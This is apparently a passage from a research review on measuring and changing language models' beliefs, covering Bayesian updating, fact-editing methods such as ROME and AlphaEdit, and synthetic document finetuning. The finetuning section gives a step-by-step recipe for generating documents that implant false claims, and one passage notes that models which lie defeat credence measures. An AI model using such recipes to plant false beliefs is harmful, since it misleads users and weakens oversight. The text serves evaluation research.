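A tester usually needs numerical degrees of belief, because most consequences of a claim are only likely and an intervention may leave a model less than certain of the claim itself. Bayesian theories call these numbers credences, and first require that credences at any one time obey the laws of probability, so that P(p) and P(not-p) add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. She should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that wins $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for one that wins $100 if it is false. If she buys both, she spends $105 and wins $100 whether or not the claim is true, so she is certain to lose $5.

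The other requirement concerns change over time. Someone who becomes certain of p should *conditionalise* on it:

P′(q) = P(q | p) = P(q and p) / P(p)

Here P is her credence before and P′ her credence afterwards. She drops every possibility in which p is false and scales up her credences in the rest proportionally until they add up to 1.

Richard Jeffrey generalised this to cases where p becomes more likely but not certain. A gambler thinks the racehorse Mudrunner does very well on muddy courses. She sees dark clouds, becomes more confident that the course will be muddy, and so becomes more confident that Mudrunner will win. Jeffrey's rule is:

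P′(q) = P(q | p) P′(p) + P(q | not-p) P′(not-p)

Let p be the baking claim, and let q be the claim that a typical bakery spends more than $5,000 a year on oven repairs. Suppose a model starts with credence 0.1 in p. It gives q a probability of 0.8 if p is true and 0.2 if p is false. An intervention then raises its credence in p to 0.95.

Before: P(q) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

After: P′(q) = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

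A second model differs only in its P(q | p), which is 0.3 because it assigns a high probability to bakeries with very hot ovens buying sturdier ones. Its credence in q starts at 0.21 and should rise to 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.295, or about 0.30. If both models moved to 0.30, a tester who looked only at the answers would give them the same mark, even though the second had updated coherently and the first had barely updated.

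The expected shift is the product of two differences:

P′(q) − P(q) = [P(q | p) − P(q | not-p)] × [P′(p) − P(p)]

The credence should change by 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51 for the first model and by 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085 for the second. For a control claim the first difference is zero, so the credence should not change, however firmly the model accepts p.

Not every coherent result is a good sign, though. A model that treated p as irrelevant to everything else could accept p, change no other answer and still satisfy Jeffrey's rule. Its acceptance of 450 °F would then be as isolated as the grammar rules that Stich denied were beliefs. The most informative downstream consequences are those that the model treated as heavily dependent on p before the intervention.

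Jeffrey's rule also assumes that P(q | p) and P(q | not-p) stay fixed. That makes sense if the intervention directly changes only the model's probability for p. Yablo argues in *Fine-Grained Evidence* (2026) that these conditional probabilities should change when someone also learns *how* p came to be true. For example, if training documents explain that bakers went up to 450 °F after ceramic ovens that hardly wear out became available, the documents are also evidence about oven wear, and the model can reasonably predict that repair bills will stay flat.

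### Cases where nobody knows the right answer

In their paper on model editing, Hase and colleagues argue that researchers often can't say what an edited model ought to conclude, partly because the answer depends on the model's background beliefs. They illustrate this with an old puzzle about ravens. Suppose someone has seen every object in the world except one, and all the ravens were black. If the last object turns out to be a green apple, she can be sure that all ravens are black. If billions of objects were still unseen, the same apple would be almost no evidence of that. Two people can therefore draw different conclusions from the same observation because they disagree about how many objects there are. Hase and colleagues recommend checking a model's background beliefs before judging its conclusions, and they knew of no earlier work on model editing that had done so.

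Other claims are compatible with several quite different worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. David Lewis suggested asking which of these worlds is most similar to the actual one, but often nobody can tell. So when a researcher implants this claim in a model, there is no agreed probability that the model should assign to Obama being American. Ordinary claims that deny a known fact have the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be many possible addresses and little reason to prefer one.

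The consequences of changing a belief are hardest to work out when many other beliefs depend on it. Researchers can at least list the possibilities for Obama and Trudeau, but they hardly know where to begin with a moon made of cheese, because the history of the solar system would have to be different. They would also have to decide whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and told the public it was rock. Hase and colleagues would still like to try such edits on a model's most central beliefs, to check that editing methods work even in the hardest cases.

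Edits also come without context. A typical one gives the model the words "The Space Needle is in" and trains it to continue with "London". A person told that the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, is in London would want to know who said so and on what evidence. *Belief Revision*, a critique of AGM and related theories, argues more generally that any account of belief change should specify what status the new information has. Hase and colleagues point out that people sometimes want a model to accept whatever it receives and sometimes want it to resist, such as when a user feeds it falsehoods. Whether an edited answer counts as a success could therefore depend on which of these they want.

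The source of a belief also affects how the belief should respond to later evidence. Jonathan Weisberg describes someone who glances at a jelly bean, sees red, and becomes more confident that it is red. If she then learns that the lighting is tricky, her confidence should fall. Jeffrey's rule, applied to the claim that the bean is red, does not allow this, because news about the lighting was irrelevant to the bean's colour before she looked and the rule keeps it irrelevant afterwards. Konek's *The Art of Learning* develops a more flexible rule, partly to deal with such cases. By analogy, a model that came to accept 450 °F because of a trade magazine should lose confidence when told that the magazine invents its articles, whereas a model that acquired the figure through a bare edit has no source to stop trusting.

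Perfect coherence also takes effort. A person who notices something puzzling usually thinks about it for a while and then moves on, which Hase and colleagues consider rational. A model working as an agent faces a similar trade-off between checking its beliefs and finishing its task. A missed consequence may therefore mean only that the model didn't spend long enough on the question. A tester can check this by letting the model reason for longer, but success would then show only that the model can derive the consequence, not that it had already used it.

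Even an ordinary claim can be hard to turn into a scored question. For example, if biologists discover a new species and establish that it is a vertebrate, how likely is it to be venomous? Most people don't know enough to answer, experts can reasonably disagree, and people are generally poor at estimating probabilities. Averaging the answers may not help, because if half the experts say 0.1 and half say 0.9, the average is 0.5, which none of them believes.

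These problems weaken some versions of the test much more than others. Even for the baking claim, a tester who has first established that the model links heat to wear can fairly expect its estimate of the repair bill to rise, though nobody could defend an exact figure. Hase and colleagues avoid the problem in their own experiment by training a small model on an artificial world in which they can calculate the correct probabilities. Other researchers write detailed backstories that specify what else would be true if the implanted claim were true.

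### Learning, supposing and making it true

A person can suppose a claim in several ways, and the conclusions they should draw depend on which way they suppose it. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2021) illustrates two of these ways with the murder of John F. Kennedy. If we suppose that Oswald *didn't* shoot Kennedy, we keep our evidence about what happened and conclude that somebody else did, because Kennedy was certainly shot. If we suppose that Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, we imagine a change to the events themselves, as if by a small miracle, and conclude that Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed.

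The same distinctions apply to the baking claim. Someone who *learns* that cakes bake at 450 °F concludes that her cookbooks, which say 350 °F, are wrong. Someone who imagines that cakes *had always needed* 450 °F will probably say that the cookbooks would have printed 450 °F. Someone who supposes the claim *for the sake of argument* can also conclude that the cookbooks are wrong, but only within the argument, and she still sets her own oven to 350 °F. A question about the cookbooks could therefore get opposite answers that are both coherent.

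Beliefs may also need to change because the world has changed. The belief revision literature calls this *update*, as distinct from revision. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* explains that in revision a believer decides which old beliefs to discard, while in update she decides what change in the world led to the new observation. The encyclopedia entry on belief revision gives the example of someone who knows that a table holds either a book or a magazine but not both. If a friend tells her that it holds a book, she should conclude that there is no magazine. If the friend says that somebody has just put a book there, she should conclude nothing about the magazine.

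Suppose she starts with credence 0.5 in each possibility. Conditionalising on "there is a book" removes the magazine-only world, so her credence in a magazine falls to zero. Lewis proposed a different rule, *imaging*, which moves the probability of each world where the claim is false to the most similar world where it is true. The world most like "magazine only" is one with both a magazine and a book, so that world receives 0.5 and her credence in a magazine stays at 0.5.

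The edit that places the Space Needle in London doesn't specify whether the tower was always there or was moved. If it was always there, photographs of it on the Seattle skyline must be fakes or mistakes, but if somebody moved it last year, they are genuine. A tester might ask a dated question, such as where the tower stood in 1990, and then check whether the model's other answers fit the same version of events. Switching versions between answers is better evidence of incoherence than choosing a version the tester didn't expect.

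The distinction also affects how a tester measures P(q | p) before the intervention. One method is to divide the model's credence in "p and q" by its credence in p, but this is unreliable for claims the model firmly rejects. If its credence in p is 0.01, conditional credences of 0.8 and 0.3 correspond to credences of 0.008 and 0.003 in "p and q". Another method is to ask the model to suppose p and then say how likely q is. In standard Bayesian theory, that answer should match the credence the model would have after learning p. But *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) found in three experiments that supposing a claim moved people's judgements less than learning it did. If models resemble people in this, the predicted shifts will be too small, and a tester may mistake a partial change for a complete one.

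### Whether models ought to be coherent

So far the discussion has assumed that a model's answers ought to fit together. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether that is a fair demand. A person with contradictory beliefs is *irrational* because she fails to meet a standard that applies to her. Something to which no such standard applies, such as a toaster, is *arational*. They argue that a model that has only been pretrained is arational, but that suitable post-training can make the standard apply to it.

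Hofweber and colleagues start from the normative view that a belief, unlike an imagining, is supposed to be true. Pretraining shapes a model's internal states to predict text, so those states are correct when they help with prediction. Even if the model forms an accurate picture of the world, the accuracy is only a means to prediction, and a simpler false picture would be better if it predicted the text better. They conclude that none of these states is a belief. They also see no reason to demand consistency from the model, since the training text contradicts itself and a good model of it should reflect that. People, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions.

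Post-training that rewards truthful answers can change this, for much the same reason as in Coelho Mollo and Millière's proposal. It gives the internal states the function of being true, so they can be beliefs. That function requires consistency, since contradictory beliefs can't all be true. Flowerman reached the opposite conclusion about all language models. Hofweber and colleagues think that training on text chosen for its truth, or a suitable connection to a camera, could have the same effect as such post-training.

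To extend the argument to credences, they need a way of measuring them. They propose asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and comparing the total probability of all replies that agree, A(p), with that of all replies that disagree, D(p):

credence in p = A(p) / (A(p) + D(p))

If replies like "yes" have a total probability of 0.6, replies like "no" have 0.2, and evasions have the remaining 0.2, the model's credence is 0.75. The definition doesn't require the credences in p and not-p to add up to 1. A model trained on contradictory text might have credence 0.6 in both.

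If the aim is truth, credences of 0.6 in both p and not-p are worse than 0.5 in both, whichever of the two is true. We can measure this by adding up each credence's squared distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. With 0.6 in both, the total is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. With 0.5 in both, it is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that obey them and are closer to the truth in every possible case. Hofweber and colleagues hold that this applies to a truth-directed model as much as to a person.

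Hofweber and colleagues don't extend the argument to Bayesian updating, because researchers edit a model from outside and the model isn't responding to evidence. They hold that its beliefs should be coherent *after* the edit, but not that it should have reached them by conditionalising. A model might accept the baking claim, leave its repair estimate alone, and stop believing that heat wears out ovens. Its new opinions are consistent with one another, so it meets their requirement, but it fails Jeffrey's rule when those opinions are measured against its old ones. A tester should ask about heat and wear again after the intervention, to distinguish this model from one that still believes heat wears out ovens but has failed to draw the conclusion.

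Hofweber and colleagues themselves point out that human raters reward what they *think* is true, so the connection to truth is indirect. But human perception arguably shows people only how things appear, so the same reasoning might imply that people have no beliefs, which few would accept. A more troublesome difficulty they raise is that post-training doesn't undo pretraining. An assistant that contradicts itself may have failed to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be accurately modeling contradictory text, and researchers can't easily tell which with today's models. To separate these explanations, they would have to train a model from the start on text whose consistency they control.

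Editing also may not use any ability the model has to revise its beliefs. Hase and colleagues point out that pretraining text and raters' labels are both fixed collections, so neither obviously trains a model to update its beliefs as new information arrives. A few extra steps of training on one sentence may have little to do with belief revision. But they also cite evidence that during further training, models sometimes rely more on sources that have proved informative, which suggests some capacity to weigh evidence. A model that fails after an edit might therefore still revise sensibly when given the same claim in a credible report, so a tester should test both methods.

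The formula for credence has a limitation that matters more for honesty evaluations. It measures what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, meaning belief as shown in answers to questions, and they accept that it won't work for a model that has learned to lie. If a model says yes to 450 °F only because it predicts that the user wants that answer, the formula still gives 450 °F a high credence, and the model's answers about ovens and budgets could be fully consistent with each other.

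## Experiments that edit single facts in the weights

Most editing experiments have used much simpler facts than the baking claim. Researchers write each fact as a *triple* of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle), and an edit replaces the object. The edit adds no text about the consequences of the new fact, so if the model gets some of them right, it is unlikely to have copied them.

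### Rewriting one entry

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where a model stores a fact. They ran the language model GPT-2 XL on sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved its activations. They then ran it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which usually stopped it from giving the correct answer. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one saved activation to measure how much of the correct answer's probability returned. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points.

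Much of this effect came from the small neural networks inside the middle layers. Meng and colleagues treat one weight matrix in such a network, W, as a memory. The layer turns the subject's name into a list of numbers k, the *key*, and W turns the key into another list, the *value* v = Wk, which carries information about the subject. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), searches for a new value v* that would make the model continue with "Paris" instead of "Seattle". It then changes W so that the key for the Space Needle leads to v*. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give a simplified form of the change:

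W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives v*. For any other key j, the output changes by (v* − Wk) × (kᵀj)/(kᵀk), so the size of this side effect depends on how much the two keys overlap, and is zero when they don't overlap. The full method also uses statistics from Wikipedia text to keep side effects small.

The formula has no term for the consequences of the new fact. A question about the architect of a Paris landmark has a different subject, and its answer will change only if the model retrieves the Space Needle's location while answering. Meng and colleagues point out that even the reversed statement, that a famous landmark in Paris is the Space Needle, needs a separate edit.

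A later method, MEMIT, inserts thousands of facts at once by spreading the change over several layers. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a safeguard for facts that an edit should not change. It collects the keys K₀ of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and permits only changes Δ for which ΔK₀ = 0, so (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀ and the memory still returns the same values for those facts. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit made the new object more probable than the old one for 98.9% of the edited facts, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced the AlphaEdit score but found that performance got worse after about 5,000 edits.

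The safeguard suits control claims, but it gives the same protection to old facts about other subjects, even when those facts should change, because it can't tell them from control claims. The standard scores don't reveal this problem. They cover the edited sentence, rewordings of it and questions about similar subjects, so an edit as isolated as Stich's grammar rules could still get perfect scores.

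Researchers can also edit a fact by giving the model a few steps of ordinary training on one sentence. This is less precise in principle, but it can work about as well as the specialised methods.

### Consistency before and after an edit

In 2021, Hase and colleagues asked whether language models have beliefs, starting from Daniel Dennett's claim that even thermostats do. The published version, *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models* (Hase, Diab and colleagues, 2023), reports tests on models with about 100 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

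The researchers first measured consistency without editing the models. When they reworded a question, the models gave the same answer 69.5% of the time on one dataset and 25.8% on another. When a model was right about a statement like "A viper is a vertebrate", it was also right about a statement that follows from it, such as "A viper has a brain", 85.6% of the time. A model that denies that vipers have brains should also deny that they are vertebrates, but the models followed this rule, the *contrapositive*, only 16.5% of the time. The gap between the last two figures suggests that the models often judged the statements separately, since a model can judge two easy statements correctly without connecting them.

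Hase and colleagues corrected answers that the models had got wrong. Agreement between rewordings rose from 61.4% to 94.5% on the first dataset and from 24.7% to 84.6% on the second. Accuracy on statements that follow from the corrected one rose from 58.3% to 75.5%. The edits were made by a *learned editor*, a second network that computes the weight changes and had been trained to produce correct answers about consequences. That special training explains little of the gain, because ordinary training reached 72.5% accuracy on the consequences. A likelier reason for caution is that the edits moved the models towards the truth, so the consequences were also true and may already have appeared in the pretraining data. Nothing in ordinary text supports the consequences of baking cakes at 450 °F.

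The results on the controls were much worse. One question in the second dataset is about an award won by the chemist Mary Good, and its control is about where she was educated. Only 47.9% of the answers to such controls stayed the same after a single edit by the learned editor, and 7.4% did after ten edits in a row.

Hase and colleagues also edited each of 10,444 claims in turn and recorded which other answers changed. They could find no clear reason why an edit changed some answers and not others, and concluded that the pattern looked essentially random. For 5% of the claims, more than 1,088 edits could change the answer. If editing A changes B, and editing B changes C, one would expect editing A to change C, but this happened only 66.6% of the time, and 24.4% on another dataset. A tester who asked only about downstream consequences could easily mistake some of these seemingly random changes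 for inference.

### Ripple effects and chains of facts

By 2023, editing methods could change a chosen fact quite reliably, and two groups built larger tests of what followed. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call the further changes that an edit requires its *ripple effects*. One of their edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. They then ask six kinds of question:

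| Kind of question | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Composition through the new object | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Now includes Carminowe's profession |
| Composition through another subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Carminowe |
| Alias | Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | Now includes Carminowe |
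| Preservation | Who are Prince's other siblings? | Still includes Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No change |

Their benchmark, RippleEdits, draws on 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects, with roughly 19 to 27 questions per edit. They scored a method only on edits that had succeeded, and only on questions where the model already knew the relevant facts. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and a third method, MEND, averaged 38 to 66% across the models. The models answered at least 86.8% of the alias questions correctly in every setting. Logical generalisation was much harder when the subject was well known. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy was 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because a famous person has more related facts that need to change.

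Cohen and colleagues also read 200 failures for each of several combinations of model and method. After a ROME edit, the model gave the old answer in only 20 to 27% of the failures. In the rest, it wrote something like "unknown", named the wrong thing or produced unrelated text. So the edits affected answers to related questions, but often by disrupting the old answer without supplying the new one.

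Cohen and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". It beat ROME by more than 10 points on one model and by 29 on another. Since "imagine" is an instruction to suppose the fact rather than accept it, the result is poor evidence of belief. It does show that the models could work out many of the consequences when the fact was in the prompt, so inability to reason cannot explain all of ROME's failures.

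Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested longer inferences with *multi-hop* questions, which require a model to combine two, three or four facts. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister in place of Boris Johnson, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" has to change too. One of the stranger cases combines two edits, which make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. Watt worked for the university, so the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator should now be headquartered in Beijing.

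Zhong and colleagues used only chains in which GPT-J could recall every original fact. They wrote three versions of each multi-hop question and gave credit if the model answered any of them correctly. Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the questions. After MEMIT, it could recall 96.2% of the edited facts but answered only 7.0% of the questions. After ROME, it answered 7.4%, which rose to 19.9% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Writing out the reasoning may have helped because it let the model state the intermediate fact and then read it back. But the unedited model also failed on most questions even though it could recall every fact involved, so the editing methods don't explain all of the failures.

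Newer methods have improved on these scores but have not closed the gap. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) offers a partial explanation for ROME's poor results on two-step questions. A model works through its layers in order, so it has to find Sunak before it can look up his wife. If the fact about his wife is in an earlier layer than the edited one, the model has already passed it by the time it finds Sunak. Writing the edit into several layers raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points, or 96%, which implies a rise from about 16% to 32%, but with some loss of precision and naturalness.

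*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a method that beat the best earlier one by a relative 9.4% on questions from MQuAKE, using Llama 3 8B. However, every method in this comparison also received the other edited facts in the chain, and an answer counted as correct if the model assigned it a higher probability than the old one, which is a much easier standard than producing the answer. On older models, *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) still found high success on the edited facts but substantially lower accuracy on multi-hop questions, with larger gaps in smaller models.

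RippleEdits scores only successful edits, which makes methods hard to compare, because one that succeeds only on easy facts can look better than it is. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in a rerun of part of the benchmark. Some methods often failed to make the edit, so the averages covered anywhere from 18 to 99 of the edits attempted.

### A small world with known answers

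All these benchmarks test consequences that follow with certainty, given the other facts. Hase and colleagues tested consequences that are only probable, using the artificial world mentioned earlier, which they built for their 2024 paper on the problems of model editing.

Hase and colleagues took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote them as bare sentences such as "Arthur Green occupation architect". The facts involve ten relations in five pairs, and in each pair the value of one relation makes some values of the other more likely. For example, where someone studied affects their probable occupation, and where they were born affects their probable citizenship. The text is deliberately unreliable. For each fact, ten sentences state an object, such as "architect", and between six and ten of them state the correct one. Other sentences call a claim true or false, or combine claims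 with "and", "or" and "not". The full text has 204 million tokens and covers 100,000 facts. They trained a model with 83 million parameters on it for about five passes, until the model could reproduce more than 90% of the facts.

They fitted an ideal Bayesian reasoner to the same text. For a basic fact, such as where a person studied, it counts the sentences that support each answer, starting every count at one:

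P(answer) = (1 + sentences supporting the answer) / (the same sum over all answers)

For a dependent fact, it averages over the possibilities for the fact it depends on:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | university) × P(university)

In one of the 5,000 test cases, the edit inserts the claim that Grace Stone Coates studied at San Salvador University. Hase and colleagues treat the edit as new evidence, strong enough to bring the ideal reasoner's credence in the claim to at least 0.95. Her most likely occupation then changes from Hollywood producer to politician, but with a credence of only 0.27, because graduates of the university go into many fields. An all-or-nothing benchmark couldn't represent such partial confidence.

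To edit the model, they trained it for 40 steps to complete "Grace Stone Coates educated at" with the new university, using a method that makes small changes to roughly the same weights that ROME edits. The results below are for the edits that should have changed a downstream answer. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's answer matched the ideal reasoner's most likely answer, and error is the average gap between their probabilities.

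| Question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Downstream fact, same subject | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Same relation, different subject | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Different relation and subject | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.01 because the correct answer changed and the model mostly kept giving the old one, not because the edit wiped out what the model had learned about occupations. Across all the edits, including those that should have left the downstream answer unchanged, accuracy on downstream facts fell only from 0.93 to 0.76. The model passed on the control claims, since its answers about other people barely changed.

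How irrational this was depends on how one builds the ideal reasoner. The training text states both people's universities and their occupations. The reasoner uses these statements to learn which occupations go with which universities, but then predicts a person's occupation from her university alone. A human who had read several times that Coates was a Hollywood producer could sensibly still believe it after learning that she had studied somewhere else. The human would be *learning* a fact about her past, while the reasoner's answer is closer to what would have happened *if she had* gone to a different university. Hase and colleagues accept that other Bayesian models are possible, and the model might have scored better against one of them. Their result still shows that the edit did not spread along a connection they had built into the world.

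They also checked the model's answers against each other, without reference to the ideal reasoner. Let A be the edited claim and B a randomly chosen one. A coherent model should satisfy four rules:

1. The probability of completing the sentence with the new university equals the probability of calling the finished sentence true.
2. P(not A) = 1 − P(A)
3. P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)
4. P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

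Rules 3 and 4 hold only if A and B are independent, which is a reasonable assumption for most pairs of random claims. Before editing, the average gap between the two sides was already 0.40 for the first rule, 0.22 for the second, 0.34 for the third and 0.21 for the fourth, which are large errors on a scale from 0 to 1. The model had memorised sentences containing "and", "or" and "not", apparently without learning what the words mean. After editing, the gap for the first rule grew to 0.52, while the other three hardly changed. Training had made the model complete the sentence with San Salvador University, but when given the full sentence, the model still did not label it true.

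### Three explanations for a failed edit

Hase and colleagues list three reasons an edit might fail to spread. The editing method may be poor, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or the model may never have had a single set of beliefs because it only simulates the many people who wrote its training text.

The experiments contain evidence for each explanation. The same models do better with the fact in the prompt, and writing an edit into more layers doubles the score, so the editing method must be part of the problem. The models' own limits must matter too, because before any editing, GPT-J failed on most multi-hop questions and the testbed model violated the rules of probability. The third explanation, that the model had no belief to revise, fits the testbed especially well, because its model had only pretraining and so had no beliefs by the standard of Hofweber and colleagues.

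A tester can narrow the possible explanations by measuring consistency before the edit and by giving the model the same claim in its prompt. Suppose a model's answers about ovens and budgets are consistent beforehand, and it draws the right conclusions when it reads about 450 °F in a credible report. If it fails after a weight edit, the editing method is the most likely cause. If its answers were already inconsistent before the edit, the failure afterward adds little information.

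Editing may not use any skill the model has at revising its beliefs. The model can exercise such a skill only while it reads, whereas a training step changes the weights from outside, so the model has no opportunity to work out what follows from the new sentence. Hase and colleagues argue that if a model can hold coherent beliefs at all, some setting of its weights should make it accept the new fact, with everything else adjusted to match. But a few training steps on one sentence only move the weights towards a setting that produces the right words. Many settings do that, and the procedure does not favour the coherent one.

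A model may be unable to revise its beliefs coherently even when it reads the new information in its prompt. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* tracked the probability that models from the Qwen3 family gave to the correct answer during games of Twenty Questions. The models struggled to update this probability as the answers came in, but further training taught them to do so coherently. Models may therefore learn to revise beliefs only if their training requires it.

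Another difficulty arises when the new belief should be less than certain. In the earlier Beyoncé example, a model could express 80% confidence in "Cowboy Carter" either as a probability or in words. Suppose a researcher wants to raise the model's credence to 95%. If she trains the probability of "Cowboy Carter" to 0.95, the model may still write that it is 80% sure. If she trains it always to write "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it", the title itself has a probability of 100%, which doesn't match the stated confidence. She may need to edit both and check that they agree. Hase and colleagues point out that post-training encourages models to express doubt in words, or to leave it out, and can make the underlying probabilities less accurate, so she can't simply choose one. The testbed model had no way to state its confidence in words, but the growing gap between completing a sentence and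 calling it true is a similar mismatch, because the edit changed one way of expressing the claim and not the other.

The testbed's 1% figure is a poor guide to what current models would do. Its model, which has 83 million parameters and was trained on bare three-part sentences, can memorise its small world but lacks the basic logical abilities of larger models, and Hase and colleagues say that a larger one might do better. Consistent with this, Cohen and colleagues found that ROME scored higher on larger models, and Smolin and Wilder found that a single inferred belief better predicts the answers of models that are more capable in general. Neither result shows that single-fact edits to a leading model would spread properly, because a more coherent model could still receive a badly made edit.

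The form in which a model receives a fact also matters. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) compared training on isolated facts with training on stories that placed each new fact in a wider setting, using models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, including one with 70 billion parameters. The models trained on stories did clearly better, and the difference was greatest when they had to apply the fact to new questions.

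## Experiments that implant facts through synthetic documents

In synthetic document finetuning, researchers train the model on tens of thousands of documents that all present the implanted claim as true, rather than on one story per fact. This changes the model's answers much more widely than editing a single fact does, and many of the changes persist when the model is challenged directly. The main exception is claims that conflict badly with what the model has already learned.

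### Writing a world where the claim is true

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, set out the method. For the baking claim, the steps are:

1. Write a backstory of several paragraphs about a world where professional bakers use 450 °F, including reasons and some implications.
2. Have a language model condense the backstory into a list of key facts.
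3. For each key fact, have it list types of document that might mention the fact, such as textbooks or news articles. It then plans particular documents of each type and writes them.
4. Have it criticise and rewrite each document, removing leftover placeholders and any mention of the true temperature.
5. Train the target model to predict the text of these documents, as in pretraining.

The backstory settles some of the questions that made single-fact edits hard to score. For example, it can specify whether a different law of gravity changes the length of the year or something else keeps it the same.

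Wang and colleagues usually trained on 40,000 documents per claim, mostly with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The documents average about 500 tokens, so each claim takes about 20 million tokens, which cost about $80 to generate. Slocum and colleagues later mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and began each synthetic document with a short tag, which the model reads but does not learn to predict. Without these additions, the trained model tended to bring up the implanted claim when users asked about other things. Other groups have since adopted the method, and Apollo Research's *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* gives advice on using it.

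Wang and colleagues found that the rewriting step helped only modestly after they fixed a bug. They had first reported a large effect, but the model writing the first drafts had never received the backstory, so the drafts sometimes contradicted it. Slocum and colleagues also found that documents work best when they agree with the backstory and state the claim directly. Realism matters much less. Replacing well-known institutions with fictional ones, or removing all signs of authority, made almost no difference.

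The researchers also added a notice to every document stating that it was synthetic and false. The notice made the training less effective at implanting egregiously false claims but made little or no difference for more plausible ones. When asked whether such documents were trustworthy, the model easily picked out the notice. A person who read thousands of articles labelled as false would not normally come to believe them. So even if this training produces something like a belief, the model does not acquire it as a careful reader would.

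### Three methods and 24 claims

Slocum and colleagues introduced the term *belief depth* for how much an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. They measured whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim under scrutiny, and whether its activations represent the claim the way they represent known truths. Their main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, and 24 claims at four levels of plausibility. Two of the levels depend on the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its training text ends.

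| Grade | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs its own cracks by absorbing methane |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | Syria's government quickly crushed an uprising in December 2024 |

The researchers implanted each claim separately by three methods. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive sets of instructions and kept the most effective. For weight editing, they broke the backstory into single sentences that replace one object with another, then used AlphaEdit. The third method was synthetic document finetuning.

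The comparison puts AlphaEdit at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the method is better suited to facts like the location of the Space Needle than to a narrative about a referendum. Short edits lost the context that connected them, while longer ones made the activations that the method relies on noisier. Slocum and colleagues gave it many more rewordings of each fact, but this did not consistently improve the results.

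### Using the claim in other tasks

The three examples described earlier come from separate tests of generality. The model wrote the oven code as a practical task, answered the heat safety questions in a test about things the claim would affect, and produced the maintenance budget as a *Fermi estimate*, a rough calculation from a chain of assumptions. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true fact, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses.

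Prompting and synthetic document finetuning both led the model to use the claims widely, though it used egregious claims less in the practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed. The document-trained models also gave answers consistent with the claims in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in English, so they had not just memorised English sentences.

The printed answers illustrate what these scores measure. One subtle claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The researchers asked the models to estimate the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes in the northeastern United States that combine psychology with quantitative finance, which might be more popular if the claim were true. The document-trained model cited the claim and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also cited it, but estimated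 $23 million. The model edited with AlphaEdit didn't mention the claim and estimated $23.4 million.

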